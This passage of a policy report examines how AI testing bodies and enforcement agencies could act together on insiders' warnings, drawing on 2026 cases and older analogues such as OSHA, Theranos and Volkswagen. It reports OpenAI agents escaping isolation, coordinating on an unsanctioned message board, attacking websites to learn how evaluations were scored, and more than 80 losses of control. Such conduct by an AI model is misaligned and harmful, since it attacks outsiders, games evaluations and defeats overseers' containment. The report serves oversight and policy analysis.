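Under the same regulation, people who voluntarily supply documents for such proceedings agree that the company's side may get access to them. It is unclear how this applies to an anonymous report that arrived before the proceedings began. An engineer may want to ask the AI Office about this before uploading a document that only a few people have seen.

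The legal basis for enforcement is the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or withdraw a model. In an emergency it can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings, if it finds at first sight that the company has broken the law.

EU officials could still choose not to pursue a claim like the engineer's. They have discretion over nearly every step, and limited staff. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that governments struggle to provide the technical expertise such work requires, and warn that dividing enforcement between the AI Office and national authorities can delay action. If the engineer's claim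 had concerned a product that another firm built on the model, a national authority might have been responsible. It could have asked for the scientific panel's help, and the AI Office would have had two weeks to decide whether to provide it.

The AI Act's research exemption could also block a claim. Lawyers have argued that it puts testing before release outside the Act, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape a test environment. The engineer's case is safer because the company released the model, and the company's duties apply to the model on the market. The company might still argue that the trial itself was exempt, and that argument would be much stronger if it had never released the model.

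### Whether referrals would end cooperation

The main objection to referrals is that testers would lose the cooperation they need from companies. If a test result could reach a prosecutor, a company's lawyers would advise it to provide as little as possible. The company might stop sending model versions without safeguards, or tell its engineers not to discuss weaknesses frankly. Testers would then learn less about every model, including those that no insider complains about.

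The loss could outweigh the gain from a few successful cases. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. A company told privately about a weakness can fix it within days, while a lawsuit can take years. This is a serious argument even if every referral is justified.

Supporters of referrals can answer that the White House's request to developers interrupted the institute's access in September 2026 even though the institute had stayed out of enforcement. But the episode also supports the objection, because it shows how easily companies can withhold a model when they have a reason to.

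Compulsory access would remove the companies' choice. The EU has taken this approach, but the evidence from its first requests for information is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered too little, perhaps because they were dealing with an enforcement agency, as the objection predicts, or perhaps because voluntary cooperation rarely produces enough. Even when the law requires a company to hand over a model and its records, engineers can still choose not to raise concerns that nobody has asked about.

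A more promising answer is to limit what testers pass on. They could tell an agency which published statement deserves attention and let the agency obtain the evidence with its own powers. In the engineer's case, the institute could tell California's Attorney General to ask for all the trials behind the safety report, without sending any results the company had supplied in confidence. Testers could share results from products on sale more freely, because anyone with an account can test those products. A company that reported its results honestly would have little to fear from such a rule, though it might still worry that officials would treat an honest disagreement about a trial as a lie.

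Companies also face public pressure to keep cooperating with government testers. SB 53 requires large developers' release reports to cover outside evaluators, so customers and journalists could see that government testers were no longer listed. That pressure is weaker when a company can replace them with a private evaluator it pays.

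## Whether testing bodies and enforcement agencies have acted together on an insider's claim

No testing body and enforcement agency are publicly known to have acted together on an insider's claim about an AI model. In the nearest cases, from 2024 and 2026, at least one of the testing body, the enforcement agency and the insider's claim was missing or had little influence on what happened.

### What would count

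A case counts as joint action if an insider supplied the claim, a testing body made a technical finding about it, and an enforcement agency used that finding, for example to demand records, bring a lawsuit or impose a fine. The insider may have supplied the claim directly, through a lawyer or through the press.

An enforcement agency has not used a test finding if it acts without reading the report. Dropping an investigation because testers could not reproduce the reported danger would count as using the finding, though the public would seldom hear of it.

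Private evaluators do similar work to testing bodies but do not count as testing bodies, because they work only when a company invites them and the company decides what they see. One of them, the American nonprofit METR, was involved in two of the four cases below.

| Case | Insider as source | Finding by a testing body | Use by an enforcement agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | No; a business partner | Tests apparently took place; results unpublished | The Commerce Department acted, apparently with little regard for the tests |
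| California's lawsuit against OpenAI, November 2026 | No known tip | None known; METR investigated | The state sued, with figures that match METR's |
| OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers, October 2026 | Yes, though they spoke to METR | None known | None known |
| Complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, 2024 | Yes | None, and none needed | None known |

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

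In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models after Amazon raised safety concerns about the company. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Amazon's contact was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department does not oversee AI testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter that took the models offline.

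Amazon's warning probably prompted the decision, though Axios leaves open how much weight Lutnick gave it. Sexton's account of a company that found a way around Fable's safeguards and alerted officials fits Amazon well, and so does the timing.

Amazon is not an insider in the sense used here. It has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, and develops competing models. It therefore knows more than an ordinary customer and could gain from either Anthropic's success or its setbacks. An Anthropic engineer with the same information would probably not have reached a cabinet secretary.

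According to Transformer, Chris Fall, who then led the US centre, received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities, and his office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Neither the results nor the method is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the centre tried to reproduce the weakness that Amazon had found. Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence and describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Bessent, Lutnick, the White House chief of staff and the former AI adviser David Sacks.

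Political influence also seems to have mattered more than testing when the government relented. Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, and the models returned on 1 July. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, but nobody has published a finding that the weakness was gone.

The centre probably had so little influence because export control law requires little proof. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require an individual company to obtain a licence simply by sending it a letter. It does not have to show that the company broke a law, and Congress has exempted most such decisions from ordinary court review, so its officials have little reason to wait for testers. An attorney general who has to persuade a judge would have much more use for them. Secrecy law cannot explain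 the centre's lack of influence, because BIS sits in the same department as the centre, and the department had announced in 2025 that the two would coordinate regularly.

The public record contains more about Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from the British institute than from the American centre. Transformer notes that the models' system card, the technical report a developer publishes with a model, lists several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre.

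### The attack on Hugging Face and California's lawsuit

California's case against OpenAI shows that an enforcement agency with no testing body to turn to builds its case from what the company has already admitted.

OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July 2026 and brought in METR to investigate. METR reported in late August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. METR reconstructed past events from evidence inside the company. Investigating a claim about a company's conduct requires the same kind of work, but government testers rarely have the access to do it.

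The California Attorney General does not mention METR or any government test in the introduction to the complaint, but the figures in the body match METR's. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) lists them as around 1,200 agents on the message board, approximately 700 attackers, and roughly 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days. The state probably took the first two figures from METR's report or from an OpenAI account that relied on it, so a private evaluator's work seems to have reached a public lawsuit without a formal referral.

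Most of the other evidence also came from OpenAI. The state alleges that the company failed to provide the continuous monitoring that its own safety framework called for. It cites OpenAI's admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times. As Boone reports, it also cites OpenAI's research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A company that publishes less would have given the state much less evidence, which gives other companies an incentive to publish less.

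Insiders appear in the complaint only as background. The state quotes current and former OpenAI employees warning of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This supports the state's argument that the matter is urgent but, as a forecast, it does not help prove either legal claim. Nothing in the introduction suggests that an employee tipped off the state about the attack. Hugging Face discovered the attack, and OpenAI says that is how it learned of it too.

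An insider may have reached other states through the press. In their letter of 4 August, the attorneys general led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026) drew on OpenAI's announcement and on press reports, including a Reuters story of 24 July in which unnamed sources said that OpenAI had failed to notice the attack for days. If any of those sources worked at OpenAI, an insider's claim contributed to an official demand. The claim was about what the company knew and when, so the states needed OpenAI's records to check it rather than a test of the model.

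California could still use a testing body's help, first in sorting out the 80 events it cites against OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the state has described these events in two ways. The press release announcing the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), calls them "cyber incidents", while the complaint calls them losses of control, only some of which were attacks on outsiders. An agent that goes past a limit and stops differs greatly from one that breaks into a database of health records, and someone has to read the logs to tell them apart. The state says OpenAI has refused to give it detailed information about all of the incidents.

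METR apparently got more information from OpenAI by invitation than the Attorney General got by subpoena. OpenAI could trust METR not to sue it. This difference supports the objection that companies will tell testers less if testers work with prosecutors. But OpenAI also chose what METR investigated, which shows the weakness of relying on invited evaluators.

METR's report may be hard to use at trial, because the hearsay rule would normally require the state to call METR's staff as witnesses. But California admits a statement that the opposing party has adopted as true. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had responded to the attack by publishing "detailed technical and independent reports". The state's lawyers could argue that this amounts to adopting them. OpenAI would answer that publishing a report does not mean agreeing with every finding.

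Technical help would matter most if the state won. Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI tests and monitors its models. Someone would then have to keep checking whether the new test environments contain the agents as models get better at escaping. The court could appoint an independent monitor, but few people outside the companies have the necessary skills, and many of them work at the US centre.

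### The dismissal of three safety researchers

While California was investigating OpenAI, the company dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute partly about their contact with METR. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said on 9 October that it had "parted ways" with Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a breach of trust, after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out, and did not say what the three had shared or with whom.

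The researchers had already published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote that the company cited the way he communicated with METR as the reason for his dismissal, without explaining further, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and was careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. All three feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

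The two accounts are more compatible than their tone suggests, because OpenAI could have enforced a real confidentiality policy against people who were sharing information for the sake of safety. The sides disagree about whether the three told outsiders more than OpenAI had authorised, and whether it would have dismissed someone who did the same for another reason. The policy, the messages and the internal investigation file would do much to settle both questions, but only a court or an agency with the power to demand documents could get them.

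State prosecutors had raised the issue of retaliation two months earlier. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition that wrote to OpenAI in August also called on it to protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct. The letter did not bind OpenAI. Chan's account mentions no government response to the dismissals.

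Whistleblower law may not help the researchers much, because neither SB 53 nor California's general labour law protects reports to a private evaluator like METR, even if the company invited it in. If the three had sent the same information to Bonta's office, which had served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, they would have had a much stronger claim to protection, provided they qualified as covered employees.

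This case, together with California's lawsuit, comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Korbak, an insider, dealt with METR as part of his work. METR published findings about the attack, and the state has sued, citing figures that match those findings. The case would meet all three conditions if METR were a government institute and Korbak or a colleague had brought it a warning. But nobody has shown that the three supplied anything that appears in METR's report, and routine cooperation with an invited evaluator is different from reporting a concealed danger. The episode still suggests how such a case could arise in practice, through a published report that a prosecutor picks up, and what the insiders who start it could lose.

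### The 2024 complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

An earlier group of OpenAI insiders did go to an enforcement agency. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that they had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces investor-protection laws. They alleged that OpenAI's employment and severance agreements made staff give up their right to SEC rewards for tips and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. They asked the SEC to make OpenAI produce all such agreements, tell current and former staff of their right to report, and pay a fine for each improper contract.

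OpenAI replied that its policies protected the right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already changed its departure process to remove terms forbidding criticism. Senator Chuck Grassley's office had received the complaint and given the newspaper a letter about it. Grassley later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

The complaint had a strong legal basis in an SEC rule, in force since 2011, that forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the commission, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to companies whose shares are not publicly traded. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 after it made departing employees give up their right to whistleblower rewards.

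The SEC has taken no public action against OpenAI over the agreements. It keeps tips confidential and often closes inquiries without an announcement, so it may have investigated and found that OpenAI had already fixed the problem, or it may never have investigated.

The claim was about the wording of contracts, which a lawyer can check by reading them, so a testing body could have added nothing. The US centre announced its first testing agreement with OpenAI that August, but nothing public connects the agreement to the complaint. The contracts do affect testing bodies indirectly, because an employee who believes that a contract forbids any contact with the government will not take a warning to a testing body or a prosecutor.

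The SEC could also need testers, however. Companies that raise money must not mislead investors about important facts, and an insider might report that a developer had told investors its model was safe when its own tests showed otherwise. The commission would then face the same technical question as California's Attorney General, but with the advantage that the US centre can lawfully do work for it because both are federal bodies.

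### Warnings that went to lawmakers, courts and the press

The best-known insider warning of 2026 went to the public and then to legislators. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that members of Congress called for new rules after Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, made his concerns public in September. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that he was due to appear before the New York City Council the next month at the request of its Speaker, Julie Menin. She had urged AI whistleblowers to testify while the council considered a package of AI bills.

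Legislators can respond to a general warning like Coxon's better than testers or prosecutors can. A hearing can turn such a warning into a proposal for new rules, but it does little for an insider with one specific, checkable fact.

The Florida Attorney General's lawsuit, by contrast, relies on warnings from experts inside and outside OpenAI, which the company allegedly ignored. The lawsuit describes harms that have already happened, such as the encouragement of self-harm, and victims can testify to them, so the agency has less need for laboratory testing.

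The Midas Project, a watchdog group, did not need an insider or a test to accuse OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had itself rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first model to reach that level (Fortune, 2026), so the dispute was over what the company's framework required at that level. SB 53 seems designed for this kind of complaint, but California has announced no enforcement action over it.

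### Cooperation without an insider

Testing bodies and enforcement agencies have also cooperated little in cases that involve no insider, at least in public.

According to Transformer, Britain's AI Security Institute feeds into regulation and works with other parts of government such as the National Cyber Security Centre. The centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations on defending their systems and cannot fine AI companies. Since February 2025 the institute has had a team on criminal misuse of AI that works with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The team's research may help police understand what criminals can do with a model, but it focuses on users rather than developers.

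Neither Ofcom nor the ICO has announced a penalty or order based on one of the institute's tests. When Ofcom opened an investigation of the social network X in January 2026 over sexualised images that users had made with the chatbot Grok, it cited reports of the images. Testers might have helped later, when the question became whether new safeguards worked. The institute's staff would be an obvious source of private advice to officials, but such advice would leave no public trace.

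In the United States, the centre's main link with other agencies is TRAINS, the taskforce on AI and national security. Its members come from departments such as Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, which want to know what models can do. None of them enforces consumer protection law against AI companies. The centre has no publicly known joint case with the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general. The commission's case against Workado used an accuracy figure from an outside test, but that test did not come from the centre.

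The clearest example comes from the EU's AI Office, an enforcement agency. Independent experts on its scientific panel helped write its formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after the containment failures, but they did not test a model. In a related field, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency has helped the Commission since 2023 to examine how large online platforms recommend content. Its scientists and the enforcers both work for the Commission, so they do not have to pass secrets between separate bodies.

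Japan founded an AI safety institute in February 2024, but its 2025 AI law lets the government investigate and advise companies without fining them, so the institute has no obvious partner that can impose penalties. South Korea has both an institute, which opened in November 2024, and a general AI law with modest fines, which took effect in January 2026. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before it would impose the fines. South Korea's privacy regulator carried out its own technical analysis in its best-known action against an AI service, over the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in early 2025. A regulator can do that when the question is where an app sends its users' data, but it would struggle to do the same for a claim about biological weapons.

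Australia may become the most interesting case. When the government announced an AI safety institute in November 2025, it said that supporting existing regulators would be part of the institute's job. A testing body that regulators are expected to consult from the start is more likely to develop a habit of acting with them on insiders' claims than one that first has to reassure companies it will never do so.

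### What the empty record can and cannot show

The lack of a known case is strong evidence about some stages of the process and weak evidence about others.

Enforcement, the last stage, is hard to hide. In most countries an agency that sues a company files a public complaint, and agencies usually announce fines to deter other companies. If a testing body's finding had led to a large penalty against a frontier developer, the company, the agency or the press would very probably have revealed it. The agency might still have concealed that the case began with an insider, as a careful agency would.

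The early stages of any joint action are mostly hidden from the public. An employee may have told the British institute about a weakness, and the institute may have confirmed it and alerted the company, which fixed it before release. The only public trace would be a line in a system card about a vulnerability the institute had found. Enforcement agencies also keep investigations confidential and drop many without announcing it, and American courts can keep some whistleblower lawsuits sealed for years.

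Less information is now public in the United States as well. Besides the halt on publishing the centre's reviews, Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department removed the details of the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explaining why.

An empty public record is stronger evidence that no cases took place if such cases usually become public. If five cases had taken place and each had an even chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be about 3%. If each had only a one in ten chance, it would be about 59%. An empty record therefore makes five completed prosecutions very unlikely, but it is almost no evidence about whether five quiet consultations took place.

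It is also too early to conclude that the two kinds of body cannot work together. Testing bodies have existed for three years, SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers over general-purpose models for four months. The Commission took two years, from December 2023 to December 2025, to fine X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, so an insider who used the AI Office's reporting tool on the day it opened could easily still be waiting for an outcome.

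There is no known case of a government laboratory confirming an engineer's warning about an AI model and a prosecutor then using it, so insiders today have no precedent to show how they might fare. Doubt that anyone would act deterred many of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, so the lack of a visible success may be keeping people silent.

Some of the gaps will narrow from January 2027, when SB 53 starts requiring California's Attorney General to report every year, in anonymous and aggregated form, on the warnings that covered employees have sent. Most of the British bodies on the list of prescribed persons already publish yearly figures on the disclosures they receive, but the AI Security Institute has no such duty because it is not on the list. Even in California, the Attorney General will not have to report whether anyone tested a claim. Including the number of warnings the office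 sent to technical experts would answer much of the question without exposing anybody.

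## What older pairs of testers and enforcers show

No testing body and enforcement agency are known to have acted together on an insider's claim about AI, so the best evidence on how such cooperation works comes from older fields. In blood testing and car emissions, warnings from employees and outside researchers led to sanctions that closed one company's laboratory and cost another billions of dollars. In workplace health and chemical safety, the technical bodies have mostly had to rely on persuasion. All four examples come from the United States.

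### NIOSH and OSHA

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 created a research body and an enforcement agency. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), part of the federal health department, studies hazards at work. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, writes safety rules, inspects workplaces and fines employers.

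Workers, unions and employers can ask NIOSH for a health hazard evaluation, a free investigation of a possible danger in their workplace. Requesters do not have to allege that anyone broke a law. A worker without a union usually needs two colleagues to back the request, and can ask NIOSH not to give the employer their name. If NIOSH finds reasonable cause, one of its officers inspects the workplace, takes samples and does the necessary tests, including medical examinations, under the regulation reproduced in Casemine's *42 CFR 85.4* (2016). The officers have a legal right to enter, and NIOSH can ask a judge for a warrant if an employer refuses. Neither the UK AI Security Institute nor the US centre has any such right at an AI company.

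The 1970 act also requires the health department to notify the Labor Secretary immediately if NIOSH finds that a substance not covered by an OSHA standard is toxic at the levels present in a workplace. An AI tester who confirmed a dangerous but lawful capability would have no duty to report it, and perhaps no lawful way to do so.

OSHA does not have to act on the finding, but it has a legal basis for doing so in the "general duty clause", which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA uses the clause where it has no specific standard, as its enforcement director explained in the *Statement of Thomas Galassi* (2013). California's SB 53 imposes no such general duty on AI developers, so the Attorney General has to find a false statement, a missing report or a broken promise.

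NIOSH's *Health Hazard Evaluation Program* (2021) reports that NIOSH had handled more than 16,700 requests by November 2021, or roughly 330 a year over half a century. NIOSH publishes the findings of its site visits without naming the company or the workers. The government sent dismissal notices to most of NIOSH's staff in April 2025, but the programme survived. A year later it launched a public dashboard that shows how many requests came from employees, unions, managers and government, according to AIHA's *New NIOSH Dashboard Highlights Its Health Hazard Evaluations* (2026).

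The evidence on what employers do afterwards is encouraging but thin. In NIOSH's *Survey Results*, which cover 130 workers and employers who gave feedback between 2013 and 2017, 76% reported that the workplace had made changes because of the recommendations, and 83% thought NIOSH had helped improve matters. These are self-reports, and employers have an obvious reason to say they followed the advice. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the programme and judged that it had a major impact on occupational health. They also suggested that following up with employers, and especially with employees, could show what had been done to reduce exposures.

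The survey counts changes in workplaces but not inspections or fines, and nobody seems to have published a figure for how often an evaluation led OSHA to act. OSHA may influence employers even when it takes no action. An employer that has a government report describing a hazard can hardly deny recognising it, which makes a later penalty under the general duty clause easier to impose. That may partly explain why, according to a NIOSH booklet, many employers try to correct problems even though NIOSH cannot compel them to.

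### The Chemical Safety Board and OSHA

The Chemical Safety Board investigates explosions and chemical releases at industrial sites. Its investigations usually start with an accident rather than a worker's warning, although it can also study hazards that have not yet caused an accident. Congress created it in 1990 and gave it the power to enter sites, take samples and subpoena documents and witnesses. It makes recommendations, many of them to OSHA, but cannot fine anyone or write binding safety rules.

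Its statute, reproduced in the Chemical Safety Board's *Legislative Authority*, settles several matters that remain uncertain for AI testing bodies:

- No agency can demand to review the Board's reports before it sends them to Congress. White House officials were able to halt the US AI centre's reports with an instruction.
- The Labor Secretary and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can see the Board's records, including trade secrets when they need them to enforce the same law.
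- Nobody can use the Board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so companies have somewhat less to fear from talking to its investigators.

The statute also requires the Labor Secretary, who oversees OSHA, to reply formally in writing within 180 days to any recommendation the Board makes to the Secretary. The Secretary must say whether the department will carry out the recommendation and give reasons if it will not do so in full. The EPA has the same duty. The Transportation Secretary has 90 days to answer recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board.

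The law sets no penalty for a late reply. In September 2002 the Board asked OSHA and the EPA to control reactive chemicals more strictly. OSHA had still not answered on 4 April 2003, two weeks after the deadline. EHS Today's *OSHA Misses Reactive Chemical Deadline* (2003) reported that both agencies had broken the law and that neither was likely to face consequences.

The dispute over combustible dust shows that even a prompt answer may change little. Fine particles of sugar, flour, wood or metal can explode when they hang in the air near a flame or spark. After three dust explosions killed 14 people in 2003, the Chemical Safety Board counted 281 dust incidents between 1980 and 2005, which together killed 119 workers and injured 718. In November 2006 it recommended that OSHA issue a general industry standard to prevent such explosions, and it also called for better warnings about dust on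 labels and data sheets, more training for inspectors, and a special inspection programme.

OSHA did some of this. It began the inspection programme in October 2007 and expanded it after an explosion at the Imperial Sugar refinery in Georgia killed 14 workers in February 2008. It changed its rules on hazard warnings in 2012. By July 2013, according to Galassi, OSHA and the states that run their own programmes had carried out more than 3,700 inspections at sites handling combustible dust and found more than 14,000 violations. Because OSHA had no dust standard, inspectors relied on other rules, such as the duty to keep workplaces clean, and on the general duty clause.

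OSHA never issued the standard. It announced in 2009 that it would write one, asked the public 69 questions, held six meetings and visited 11 sites. Galassi told the Board in 2013 that OSHA "strongly agrees" that a federal regulation was the best course. He also cited a government estimate that OSHA takes seven years on average to issue a standard. That day the Board voted to classify OSHA's responses on dust and six other recommendations as unacceptable. OSHA dropped the dust rule from its agenda in 2017.

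In May 2017, dust explosions at the Didion corn mill in Wisconsin killed five workers and injured 14. In December 2023, the Chemical Safety Board replaced its earlier recommendations with a more detailed one, listing 13 elements that a combustible dust standard should contain (*Recommendation Status Change Summary*, 2023). As of February 2026, more than 19 years after the Board's first recommendation, OSHA had not begun making a general industry standard, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board Renews Call for OSHA Standard on Combustible Dust* (2026).

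OSHA and the Chemical Safety Board disagree about whether OSHA met its duty to answer the Board's recommendations. Galassi maintained that OSHA had replied on time to every recommendation under review. The Board's chairman complained that many years had passed in some cases "without a definitive OSHA response". Both can be right, because a letter promising to consider a rule meets the deadline without settling whether OSHA will issue it. The Board can only keep asking for an answer, and under its *Board Order 022*, staff send a reminder after 90 days without a reply and propose an "unacceptable" label after 270 days.

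The duty to answer still has some value because it produced a public record of who had asked for what, and when. After the Didion explosion, OSHA could not claim that nobody had warned it. The EU's scientific panel on AI gets its answer far sooner, but the AI Office can close an alert without giving reasons. An insider whose warning led to an alert could therefore find it harder to learn what came of the warning than a dust expert could in the United States.

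The Board's formal independence has not made it strong. The law provides for five members, but the letterhead of a May 2026 letter from the Chemical Safety Board (2026) lists only two. The White House proposed closing the Board in its budget for 2026.

### Theranos

Theranos, a Californian company, promised to run a full range of blood tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. It used its own device, the Edison, for some tests and commercial machines for most of the others. Device makers need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration before they sell an instrument to laboratories, but Theranos used the Edison only in its own laboratory, so it did not need clearance. An AI model that a company uses only internally can avoid pre-release testing in much the same way.

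The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, regulates blood laboratories. Laboratories must show that they can produce accurate results, partly through proficiency testing. An approved organisation sends them samples several times a year, and a laboratory passes if its results are close to the average for similar laboratories. It must handle these samples the same way it handles patients' blood.

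In early 2014 Theranos staff ran some samples on both the Edison and commercial machines, and the results differed for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and prostate cancer. Former employees told the Wall Street Journal that Ramesh Balwani, the company's president, ordered them to report only the commercial machines' results (Carreyrou, *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology*, 2015). At the time, Theranos was using the Edison for the same tests on patients.

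In March 2014 a Theranos employee using the alias Colin Ramirez described this to New York State's public health laboratory, which ran a proficiency-testing programme that Theranos took part in. The employee was Tyler Shultz, whose grandfather, the former Secretary of State George Shultz, sat on the company's board, according to Longreads (2016). Stephanie Shulman, who directed the state's laboratory evaluation programme, replied that the practice would violate state and federal requirements and sounded like "a form of PT [proficiency testing] cheating". She could answer at once because a written rule covered the question and she knew it well.

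Shulman referred the employee to the laboratory's investigations unit rather than passing the email on herself. The state health department later confirmed to Carreyrou that it had received a formal complaint in April 2014 and forwarded it to CMS. The employee therefore had to take a further step for the complaint to reach CMS, and a more frightened one might have stopped after the first reply. The complaint also went from a state office to a federal agency, which seems easier than any route an AI tester could use today to send a claim from a federal agency to a state one.

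There is no public evidence that CMS acted on the complaint in 2014. Its inspectors had last visited in December 2013, according to Fortune (2016), and laboratories normally have an inspection every two years. In September 2015 a second former employee, Erika Cheung, wrote to CMS. That complaint alleged that managers had told staff to keep testing patients with the company's devices despite accuracy problems, according to Reuters' *U.S. health regulators probe Theranos complaints* (2015). CMS inspectors arrived unannounced the same month, about 17 months after New York received the formal complaint and about three months before a routine visit was due.

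CMS called the visit a "recertification and complaint survey", so complaints were part of the reason for it, but the agency's letters do not show how much the complaints hastened it. The newspaper's exposé appeared in October, after the inspection had begun, so it cannot have prompted the visit.

CMS then followed a strict timetable for sanctions. On 25 January 2016 it told Theranos that its failings posed immediate jeopardy to patients' health and gave it ten days to show it had corrected them. The company asked for more time and answered on 12 February. In March the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (2016) rejected the answer because it cited documents missing from the file and asserted that patients were unaffected without explaining how the laboratory knew. CMS found the laboratory had broken five major requirements. Among other failings, it had no quality control procedure for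 the Edison until 15 May 2014, months after it started testing patients.

In July 2016 CMS revoked the Theranos laboratory's certificate, which barred its owners from running any laboratory for at least two years. It also fined the company $10,000 a day from 12 July, according to FDAnews' *CMS Imposes Sanctions on Theranos; Bans CEO from Lab for Two Years*. By then Theranos had voided all patient results from its Edison device for 2014 and 2015, at least 50,000 of them. CMS did not have to prove in court that the device gave wrong results, because the laboratory had to show CMS that it met the rules and failed to do so.

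CMS never upheld Shultz's specific allegation, and Theranos stressed publicly that the agency had issued no finding on proficiency-test cheating. But its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, conceded at her trial that the inspection report vindicated the quality control concerns that Shultz and Cheung had raised in early 2014. An insider can correctly report that there is a problem but describe a different violation from the one investigators eventually establish.

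The inspection report then helped prosecutors. In *USA v. Holmes* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the fraud convictions of Holmes and Balwani and approved the use of the report as evidence of what Holmes knew. The court also held that some of the technical testimony from former laboratory staff went beyond what witnesses can give without qualifying as experts, but that this did not affect the verdict. AI engineers who testify about their own tests would probably face the same dispute.

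The jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges about patients. In her case, it was easier to prove fraud in what she had told investors than a crime against patients who received wrong results.

### Volkswagen

Car makers cannot sell a new model in the United States until the EPA certifies that it meets emission limits. Volkswagen's diesel cars had to stay below 0.07 grams per mile of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases. The Clean Air Act also forbids "defeat devices", which weaken a car's emission controls in normal driving. The EPA and the California Air Resources Board, the state's air quality regulator, run their own vehicle laboratories.

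The warning about Volkswagen's diesel cars came from the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group that wanted to show diesel cars could be clean. The group paid West Virginia University to test three of them, and in 2013 the university's engineers drove the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly met the limit. Both Volkswagens passed when tested on rollers in the Californian regulator's laboratory.

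The researchers published their results in May 2014 and told both regulators. California opened an investigation, and Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 Volkswagen recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software update that it claimed would solve the problem. From May 2015 California's engineers checked this claim by testing updated cars in the laboratory and on the road. They found that emissions were still too high and varied the test to look for the cause. They gave the results to Volkswagen and the EPA in July.

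The two regulators then told Volkswagen that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the discrepancy. Car makers need a new certificate for every model year, and without one Volkswagen could not sell the new diesels. On 19 August a Volkswagen employee told Californian officials that the cars treated emissions differently in the laboratory and on the road. This was against instructions from superiors in Germany, according to the statement of facts Volkswagen accepted when it later pleaded guilty. The company formally admitted to the defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September, covering about 482,000 cars.

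When the employee came forward, the regulators already knew that the emissions were illegal. The disclosure explained why and gave them evidence of deliberate cheating. Meanwhile, about 40 other employees destroyed evidence by deleting thousands of documents, according to the same statement of facts.

In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion on buying back cars, compensating owners and reducing pollution. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to three crimes and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. A manager and an engineer from the company went to prison in the United States.

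### What went with action

| | NIOSH and OSHA | Chemical Safety Board and OSHA | Theranos | Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the claim | Workers, unions, employers | Accidents | Two employees | University researchers, then an employee |
| Right of entry | Yes | Yes, after an accident | Yes | Not needed, since the cars were on sale |
| Deadline | None for OSHA to act | 180 days for OSHA to reply | Ten days for the company | The next model year's certificate |
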